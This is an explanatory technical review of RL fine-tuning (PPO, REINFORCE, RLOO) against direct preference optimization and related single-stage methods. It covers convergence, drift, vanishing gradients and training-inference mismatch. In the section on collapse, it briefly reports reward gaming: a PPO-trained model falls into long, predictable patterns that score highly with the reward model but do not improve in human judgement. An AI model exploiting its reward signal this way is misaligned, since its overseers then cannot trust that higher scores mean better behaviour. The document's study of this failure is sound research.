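# Convergence, drift and distribution mismatch in RL fine-tuning of language models, compared with single-stage preference training

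## The two training procedures and the claim that one is stable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it largely because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits work from 2017 with popularising the standard method, which became a main step in building chat assistants such as GPT-4 and Claude. In its classic form, RLHF trains a second model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error guided by a score, to push the language model towards high-scoring text.

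In May 2023 a group at Stanford published an alternative to RLHF called direct preference optimization (DPO). It learns from the same kind of comparisons but replaces the separate scoring model and RL with a loss function like those used to train ordinary classifiers. In its abstract, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and describes DPO as stable. Many later papers have repeated the contrast, often without defining "unstable".

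### RLHF in three steps

RL researchers call the model being trained a policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The SFT model is the starting point for the later steps, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, π_ref, which developers use to measure how far the policy has moved.

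Next comes the reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset: a user asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred the latter. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It says that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

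$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave every prediction unchanged.

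The last step is RL. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips each update to limit its size. RL is necessary because generating text means choosing discrete words, so developers cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the model's parameters. The objective has two parts:

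$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the expected reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by the coefficient β, on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

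### The best policy, and DPO's shortcut to it

This objective has an exact solution, which researchers had derived before DPO. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so for a single prompt, with x left out of the notation, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^{r/β}, both terms then fit inside one logarithm:

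$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model reweighted by reward. Its values do not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing by their sum, Z(x), makes it one. Call that distribution π\*. The expression above now equals KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π\* itself, written here with the prompt restored:

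$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8. Let their rewards be 1 and 0, and let β be 0.5. The better response's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.39, so the weights are 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum gives the better response a new probability of about 0.65.

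The optimal policy still gives the worse answer a third of the time because giving the better answer more often would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. Its reward is 0.65 and its KL divergence is about 0.47, which gives a penalty of 0.24 and a net of 0.41. A policy that always gave the better answer would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, for a net slightly below the reference model's 0.2. The optimal policy would give the better answer more than 99.9% of the time if β were 0.1, but only 23% of the time if β were 5.

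For a real language model nobody can compute π\* from the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels. Let s_π(y) stand for β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is β times the log-ratio of a policy π to the reference model. Then:

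$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(s_{\pi^*}(y_w) - s_{\pi^*}(y_l)\big)$$

What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown π\* and fit it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model. That gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - s_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the two-response example, a reward difference of 1 means that annotators pick the better response 73% of the time. With enough such labels, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 1. That happens when the policy gives the better response a probability of 0.65, since 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8)] is about 1. This policy also solves the RL problem, and DPO reaches it without generating any responses.

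Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Their derivation assumes that the policy is flexible enough to represent any distribution and that annotators behave as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), one of whom also co-wrote the DPO paper, deny that the two methods are equivalent in practice.

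### What "single-stage" refers to

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as a "single stage policy learning approach", and researchers have since applied the label to methods that leave out quite different parts of the training procedure.

"Single-stage" most often means that there is no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call reward modelling followed by RL "two-stage" and DPO "one-stage". They do not count SFT, although DPO normally starts from an SFT model too. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes two other losses of this type, which alter DPO's formula. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target gap of 1/(2β) between the preferred and rejected log-ratios and penalises the squared distance from it, to curb overfitting. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model, compares average log-probabilities to reduce the effect of length, and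 sets a target margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes the separate SFT step. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and found that the probability of the rejected responses rose too. SFT trains the model on the general style of the dialogue, and its loss has no term that lowers the probability of rejected responses. ORPO therefore adds a term that compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds are a response's probability divided by one minus that probability. The model learns from both the SFT loss and the preferences in one training run, without a reference model.

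"Single-stage" can also mean that the reward model and the policy are trained together. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that merges SFT, reward modelling and RL into one optimisation problem, but keeps the reward model and the RL that DPO was designed to remove. The claim about stability concerns methods that update the policy directly from comparisons, and "single-stage preference training" refers to those unless qualified.

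### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

The choice between RL and DPO is separate from the choice of data, though the two are easy to confuse. Training is online if it generates new responses as it goes, and offline if it uses a fixed dataset. It is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from another model, a human writer or an outdated copy of the policy.

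*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) follows the usual convention of calling the original RLHF online, because it samples from the current policy, and DPO offline, because it uses fixed samples from the reference model. But the DPO loss requires only a prompt and two ranked responses, which can come from any source. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts that as an advantage because developers can train on another model's output. They can also train on the policy's own output. In the online and iterative variants that *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes, the current model writes several candidates, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the model trains on that pair with the DPO loss before the next round. The theoretical appendix to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) covers both settings with one formulation,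 in which offline DPO is the case where the source of the responses never changes.

RL can also use either fresh or stored data. PPO normally generates fresh responses, as does group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. Offline RL learns from stored examples with rewards attached.

| | Fixed dataset | Responses generated during training |
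|---|---|---|
| RL on a reward | Offline RL | PPO or GRPO, as in RLHF |
| Loss on preference pairs | DPO as first published | Online or iterative DPO |

Whether a run is online is also separate from whether it is on-policy. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates the responses and the policy starts as a copy of that model, so the data are on-policy for the first update and less so with each later one, although the whole run is offline. A run that keeps collecting new responses from another model is online but off-policy. Classic RLHF is a mixture, because it trains the policy on text the policy has just generated and the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. An experiment that compares online PPO with offline DPO therefore changes both the algorithm and the data.

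### What the critics said in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the instability to noise in the RL gradient. This noise can be reduced by subtracting from each reward a baseline that reflects how well the reference model would do on that prompt. The ideal baseline is β log Z(x), which nobody can compute. Practitioners either train another network to estimate a baseline, which can itself be hard to optimise, or subtract the score of one human-written answer, which is a crude estimate. Leaving the baseline out does not change the optimum, but it can make learning unstable. DPO needs no baseline because Z(x) cancels out.

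Their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, are consistent with this account but do not quite test it. In one, a model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Over 22 runs, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO optimised the classifier directly, so an inaccurate reward model cannot explain the result. The result does depend on how well PPO was set up, and the experiment included both an off-the-shelf implementation and one that had been tuned further. The experiment also compares the reward that each method achieved, which does not show whether any PPO run broke down.

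In a survey of RLHF's problems published the same year, Casper and colleagues wrote that deep RL is unstable, often highly sensitive to its starting point and difficult to reproduce. The causes they listed include random exploration and biased value estimates. The works they cite for the instability date from 2018, before RLHF was common practice for language models, and concern deep RL in general. They also wrote that a reward model trained before RL starts will usually be inaccurate away from its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go". They classed both problems as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them, and listed DPO among the supervised techniques that might complement or replace RL.

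Open-source developers had more practical reasons to take an interest. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the spring of 2023, and that most openly available "aligned" models had been through only SFT. Rafailov and colleagues also had trouble with a public PPO-trained dialogue model, finding no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned base model. DPO was much less demanding for a small team because it needs no reward model in memory and no text generation during training, and its loss takes a few lines of code.

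According to Lambert, people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked for DPO, which is slightly at odds with the paper's claim that the method needs almost no tuning. Models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 followed. *Zephyr* (2023) reported a 7-billion-parameter chat model, trained with DPO on comparisons labelled by AI, that outscored Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

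The claim that RLHF is unstable spread along with DPO. Hong and colleagues cited the DPO paper for it when they introduced ORPO, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists better training stability as a benefit of leaving RL out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still names distribution shift, reward hacking and unstable optimisation as central concerns of RLHF. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that DPO-type training can be unstable too, and *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) criticises RLHF for instability and DPO-type methods for having no means of controlling drift.

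### The argument for single-stage training

"Unstable" can refer to three different problems, and a run can have any one of them without the others. In the two-response example, a run fails to converge if the probability of the better response keeps swinging or settles somewhere other than 0.65. Policy drift is movement away from the reference model. The objective is meant to produce some drift, here from 0.2 to 0.65, so drift is a problem only when it goes further or brings no benefit. Distribution mismatch is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it is used on. It would arise if the policy produced a third response, unlike any the annotators had compared, and the reward model had to score it.

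With the complaints separated, the case for single-stage training looks like this:

1. RL against a reward model often fails to converge.
2. It makes the policy drift away from the reference model.
3. It uses the reward model on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.
4. Single-stage methods reach the same optimum by supervised learning on the comparisons.
5. Therefore single-stage methods avoid failure to converge, drift and distribution mismatch.

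None of the works above gives the full argument. Rafailov and colleagues make the claims about convergence and the shared optimum, Casper and colleagues make the one about the reward model, and concern about drift dates back to the introduction of the KL penalty. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that all three problems come from the RL procedure itself, not from the objective or the human comparisons, both of which DPO keeps unchanged. This assumption could hold for convergence but not for drift, or vice versa.

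## Why RL fine-tuning can fail to converge

The argument for single-stage training starts from the claim that RL against a reward model often fails to converge. Researchers call training unstable in at least four situations. The policy can collapse, becoming sharply worse and often worse than the SFT model it started from. The reward can stall even though better responses exist. The same recipe can produce noticeably different models when the random seed or a setting changes. Finally, a run can converge smoothly to a bad policy because the reward model gives high scores to text that people dislike. This last problem counts as overoptimisation, since the optimisation worked but the objective was wrong. The other three are failures of optimisation and start at different points in the training loop.

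### One PPO update

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO as needing four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model predicts how much reward a partly written response will receive once it is finished.

Each update starts with the policy generating perhaps a thousand responses to a batch of prompts. These are a tiny sample of everything it could generate, so any average over them is noisy.

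The reward model then scores each response. PPO treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, but the score arrives only at the last token. The other tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty, so the algorithm has to estimate which of perhaps several hundred tokens contributed to the score. The reward model also makes errors at this step, and a larger batch does not average them out.

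The value model spreads that late score over the earlier tokens. It takes s_t, the prompt plus the tokens so far, and predicts the remaining reward, V(s_t). It is trained to minimise the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed, but this target moves because the policy changes with every update. Developers often initialise the value model as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only complete responses.

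From the predictions PPO computes an advantage for each token, which estimates how much better things went than expected. With r_t for the reward at token t, the usual estimate is

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the actual reward that followed minus V(s_t). The resulting gradient is correct on average but noisy. At 0, the estimate uses only the next token's outcome and relies on V for the rest, which reduces the noise but adds the value model's errors to the gradient.

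The value model's prediction serves as the baseline, and the two-response example shows how much noise a baseline can remove. The policy gives the better response with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With no KL penalty and one sampled response per update, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the better response averages 0.16. Raising the rewards to 11 and 10 leaves this average unchanged, but a single sample now gives a gradient of 8.8 for the better response and −2 for the worse one, so four updates in five push the policy the wrong way. The standard deviation is 4.32. Subtracting the average reward of 10.2 cuts it to 0.24 and leaves the mean gradient at 0.16. Without the subtraction, it would take about 730 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the mean gradient; with it, two or three would be enough.

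PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. To correct for this, it multiplies each advantage by a probability ratio, ρ_t, which is the current policy's probability for the token divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. (Numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it also disturb this ratio, and can themselves cause a collapse.) PPO then clips the ratio, maximising the average over tokens of

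$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. Its probability can still move further, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. Clipping also applies only when the probability has moved in the direction the advantage favors. If a token has a negative advantage and its ratio of new to old probability has climbed well above 1, it isn't clipped, and its gradient grows with the ratio.

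### Runs that stall

A gradient can be too small as well as too noisy. Suppose one in 1,000 responses to a prompt gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. A batch of 64 samples contains no success about 94% of the time, since 0.999⁶⁴ is about 0.94. Every response in such a batch has the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves each with an advantage of zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient.

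More samples would find a success eventually, but the exact gradient, averaged over every possible response, is tiny too. In the terms of the two-response example it is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, where before it was 0.16. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For a prompt x, let V(x) be the policy's expected reward and σ_r(x) the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. Then

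$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\ \le\ 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma_r(x)^{2/3}$$

where L is the response length and γ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The policy can make one response likelier only by making others less likely, and if all its likely responses earn the same, moving probability among them gains nothing. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side. A policy whose likely answers are all equally bad therefore gets as little gradient as one whose answers are all equally good. The same holds for PPO at the start of each iteration, when every ratio is 1.

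Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no spread. On two of these three, the initial spread of a prompt's rewards correlated at nearly 0.5 with how much RL changed its average reward. For supervised training, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16. Poor exploration could also explain this pattern, so they built classification tasks with few enough outputs to compute the gradient exactly. RL still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the low-spread inputs, while supervised training reached one quickly.

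On a question-answering dataset, PPO reached a reward of 0.10 with default settings, and did worse with higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or an entropy bonus. Running SFT before RL raised the reward to 0.54. SFT on 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual steps, was enough to reach 96% of that reward. RLHF normally begins with SFT, so the standard pipeline already partly addresses the problem. None of these experiments used a reward learned from human feedback.

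Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) later closed most of that gap in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. One reward model was deliberately flattened, so that it ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. True quality rose much more slowly with it than with reward models that misranked a third of the pairs of the policy's own responses but separated their scores more widely. Across the reward models, the spread of the scores correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both, partly because the set included the flattened model. With only a handful of reward models, the exact figures mean little, but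 the direction agrees with the theory. With longer training, the less accurate reward models lost their advantage or steered the policy towards worse responses.

The 2025 paper also shows that the spread of reward scores depends on the policy. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses can give nearly identical scores to another's, and in the experiments the best reward model differed between starting policies. A run that uses a highly ranked off-the-shelf reward model can therefore stall even if the RL code is correct. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges small score differences but also enlarges the reward model's errors by the same factor.

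A flat reward curve does not always mean that training has stalled. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a mathematics run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the loss was exactly zero on 70% of the steps, where the responses to each prompt had either all succeeded or all failed. The model learned steadily on the other steps. In Verma's runs, the training reward also lagged 50 to 100 steps behind the model's real ability. The useful check is the share of prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. If that share is low, a flat reward may only be lagging behind the model's ability. If it is high and accuracy on held-out problems is also flat, the run has stalled and needs different data or a different reward.

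### Runs that collapse, and what fixed them

Zheng and colleagues ran a plain version of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model and saw what they called "pattern collapse". The policy fell into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, and its responses became longer and more predictable. The training loss converged stably and the reward kept rising, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. This is closer to smooth convergence to a bad policy than to a breakdown of the optimiser, so it fits poorly as evidence for the first premise, though people often cite it as such. Zheng and colleagues concluded that reward and loss are poor guides to whether PPO is working, and recommended watching response length, perplexity (how unpredictable the text is) and KL divergence.

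They then tried the known adjustments to PPO one at a time. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising and clipping the rewards kept training steady for a while, though the curves suggested that the same problem would appear later. A KL penalty on each token kept it steady for longer. An entropy bonus was so sensitive to its settings that they advised against it. Training the value model before updating the policy made early updates smoother. Starting PPO from a model that had not been through SFT failed outright, as expected from the vanishing-gradient results.

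Zheng and colleagues' combined recipe, PPO-max, ran for 10,000 steps without trouble. Human judges preferred its English responses on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the SFT model's on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the split was 44% to 30%. Zheng and colleagues say they were aiming more for stability than for the best final model, and that stability does not guarantee the best final model.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer case of collapse, in programming. The researchers trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of competition problems at three levels. The reward was 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, so training used no reward model. They started from a baseline PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. The code scores are the share of problems that at least one of five attempts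 solved. The dialogue column shows a separate reward model's scores for a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with the same changes.

| | Dialogue | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
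| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Baseline PPO cut the model's score on introductory problems by more than half, and the full recipe raised it above the SFT model's score. Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but on introductory problems advantage normalisation (subtracting the batch's mean advantage and dividing by its standard deviation) accounts for 20 of the 26 points recovered. They added the changes cumulatively, so the gain from each might differ if the order changed. The table doesn't report variation between runs.

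On dialogue, the same baseline PPO achieved more than nine-tenths of the full recipe's improvement, so testing on dialogue alone would have missed the instability seen on code. With a 7-billion-parameter code model, the full recipe prevented the damage but produced no gain. It scored 29.4% on introductory problems, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%.

The moving reference model, a different kind of fix from the other two, replaces the frozen SFT model with a running average of the policy's recent parameters. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. But once the reference moves, the policy is no longer heading for the optimum π\* derived in section 1, and the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the starting point. The change improves scores but gives up some control of drift.

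*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source training library with many of these adjustments built in. The library normalises rewards and advantages, initialises the value model from the reward model, and freezes the policy at first while the value model learns. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the value model's learning rate was 18 times the policy's, and each batch held 1,024 responses. The reward rose steadily, and the loss and KL divergence stayed level. These curves do not rule out pattern collapse, so a comparison with the SFT model is more useful. GPT-4 preferred the trained model in about 64% of comparisons, with a standard error of 4 points.

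According to Xu and colleagues, advantage normalisation and large batches were already widely used elsewhere in RL, but few people had studied them for RLHF. Some of the instability that language-model developers encountered in 2023 therefore came from running PPO without its usual settings.

### Doing without most of PPO

If PPO's many parts cause the trouble, another solution is to remove them. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO was designed for a harder problem than RLHF. In robotics or games, a policy often starts from random parameters, and one bad update can ruin it. After SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy and its updates smaller.

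They tested this by taking PPO apart. The reward rose as λ went from 0 to 1, so the bias from relying on the value model did more harm than the noise it removed. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no damage. They then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole response as one action and needs no value model. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one:

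$$\hat{A}_i = R(y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(y_j)$$

In GPT-4 evaluations on a summarisation task, RLOO's output beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 71% for plain REINFORCE with a running-average baseline and 68% for PPO. On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 64% for RLOO, 55% for REINFORCE and 32% for PPO.

That last gap is suspiciously large. The PPO model's dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, while every other method's averaged between 39 and 104, which looks more like the result of a badly tuned run than a limit of the algorithm. The summarisation result is more reliable, and it suggests that a simple method can match or beat PPO and that much of what makes PPO delicate is optional in RLHF.

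A strong starting policy that concentrates its probability on a few similar responses gives a less noisy gradient, but also a smaller one if those responses all earn about the same reward. Simplifying the algorithm to REINFORCE or RLOO does not fix stalling, because both follow the same expected gradient as the policy-gradient methods that Razin and colleagues analysed, and the 2025 experiments on reward models that slow training used RLOO itself.

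The finding about clipping does not carry over to every setup. Ahmadian and colleagues trained on responses generated by a nearly identical version of the policy. Large runs often generate text and train at the same time, so the responses can come from a policy several updates old. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied such runs on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that how the loss handled the probability ratio was among the most important design choices. Some designs that looked fine at first became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, so stability in a short run is only limited evidence that a long run will be stable.

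Their final recipe, ScaleRL, is the best evidence that RL on a language model can converge predictably. For each run they fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems, R, as a function of computing time, C:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the point at which it has made half the gain, and B is the steepness. In the largest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. ScaleRL raised the ceiling by leaving out prompts whose responses all earn the same reward and prompts the policy already solves at least 90% of the time.

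Khatri and colleagues also compared three ways of normalising advantages, one of which did not divide by a standard deviation, and found almost no difference. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that normalisation fixed a failing run. A likely explanation is that all three versions subtract the average reward for the prompt, which removes most of the noise, whereas Xu and colleagues' baseline PPO relied on a learned value model and had rewards as large as 10. Lists of "tricks" are hard to transfer between recipes because an adjustment that is essential in one can be redundant in another.

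ScaleRL used no learned reward model and no KL penalty, so it doesn't show how well classic RLHF converges. It is still evidence against the idea that RL on language models is inherently unstable. Of the problems discussed so far, gradient noise comes with RL, but baselines and larger batches control it. The collapse on APPS came from the training recipe. Vanishing gradients are arguably the most intrinsic to RL, since they follow from maximising expected reward over a policy's own samples. Developers can only work around them with SFT, easier prompts or a reward model that gives the policy's responses clearly different scores.

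### How much results vary from run to run

Repeating a run with different random seeds helps show whether its success was luck. Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times and estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 on the final pass rate. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of RL for programming, used three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1 percentage point for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

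Verma's runs, on one or a few GPUs, varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The number of runs needed per method to detect a true difference Δ, when the standard deviation is σ, is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5 points of spread, a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain nearly 100. At 1 point of spread, a 2-point gain takes only 4. Most comparisons of training methods use one to three runs, which may be enough for a large model with a settled recipe and is nowhere near enough for Verma's setup.

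The spread across seeds can also differ between tasks within one study. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses RL to adjust an image fed to a frozen model. On four tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.1 points over three seeds, but on a fifth the three runs ranged from 68% to 83%. The spread also depends on what varies between runs. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a small component with RL to help a frozen model choose answers, repeating a run with the same seed moved the score by 0.001, while changing the seed for the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.005.

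Many papers report how much a model's score varies between repeated tests, which can look like variation between training runs. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) gives a spread of about 6 points on a mathematics competition, but states that this comes from testing the same model four times. The spread doesn't show what a second training run would have produced.

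Data on failure rates are even scarcer. The ART paper mentions one failed seed, on another model, and Verma catalogues many broken runs, but neither gives a failure rate for RLHF. Verma points out that most published runs are ones that worked. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 trains a policy against a learned reward model from many seeds and counts how often it collapses or stalls. The "often" in the first premise is therefore unquantified, and the best-documented failures come from recipes that developers have since changed.

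## Numerical differences between the model that samples and the model that learns

Some training collapses begin in the software that runs the algorithm. Large RL systems keep two copies of the policy. An inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM, generates responses quickly, and a training engine recomputes the probabilities of their tokens and calculates the gradients. After each update, the system copies the new weights to the inference engine. The two copies should give every token the same probability, but the probabilities differ slightly, so training that is on-policy by design becomes slightly off-policy.

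The differences arise because computers round the result of each operation, which makes the order of operations matter. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. An inference engine generates one token at a time, while a training engine processes a whole response at once, so they add the same numbers in different orders. The resulting gap in token probabilities is tiny on average but large for a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1, which means one engine gave those tokens about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

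### How small differences add up

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so consistent errors compound. Suppose the inference engine gives each token it samples a probability 0.1% higher than the training engine does. A 200-token answer is then 1.2 times as probable under the inference engine, and a 10,000-token answer is about 22,000 times as probable (1.001^10,000). If errors of the same size were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would largely cancel, and the two probabilities would typically differ by only about 10% after 10,000 tokens. Real errors never cancel completely, because the inference engine more often samples the tokens to which it gives too high a probability.

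Errors can also compound from one update to the next. Let μ be the policy as the inference engine computes it and π the policy as the training engine computes it. Let R be the reward and s the gradient of log π for a token, which is the direction that makes the token more likely. Marek and Ryabinin split the average update at a given point in a response into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R]\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[s]+\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu}(R,s)$$

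The covariance carries the useful information about which tokens lead to higher rewards. The product before it is zero when the engines agree, because s averages to zero over a policy's own tokens. When they disagree, it pulls the trained model towards the inference engine's version of it, regardless of which tokens earned the reward. (Marek and Ryabinin call this pull "drift", but it is separate from policy drift away from the reference model.)

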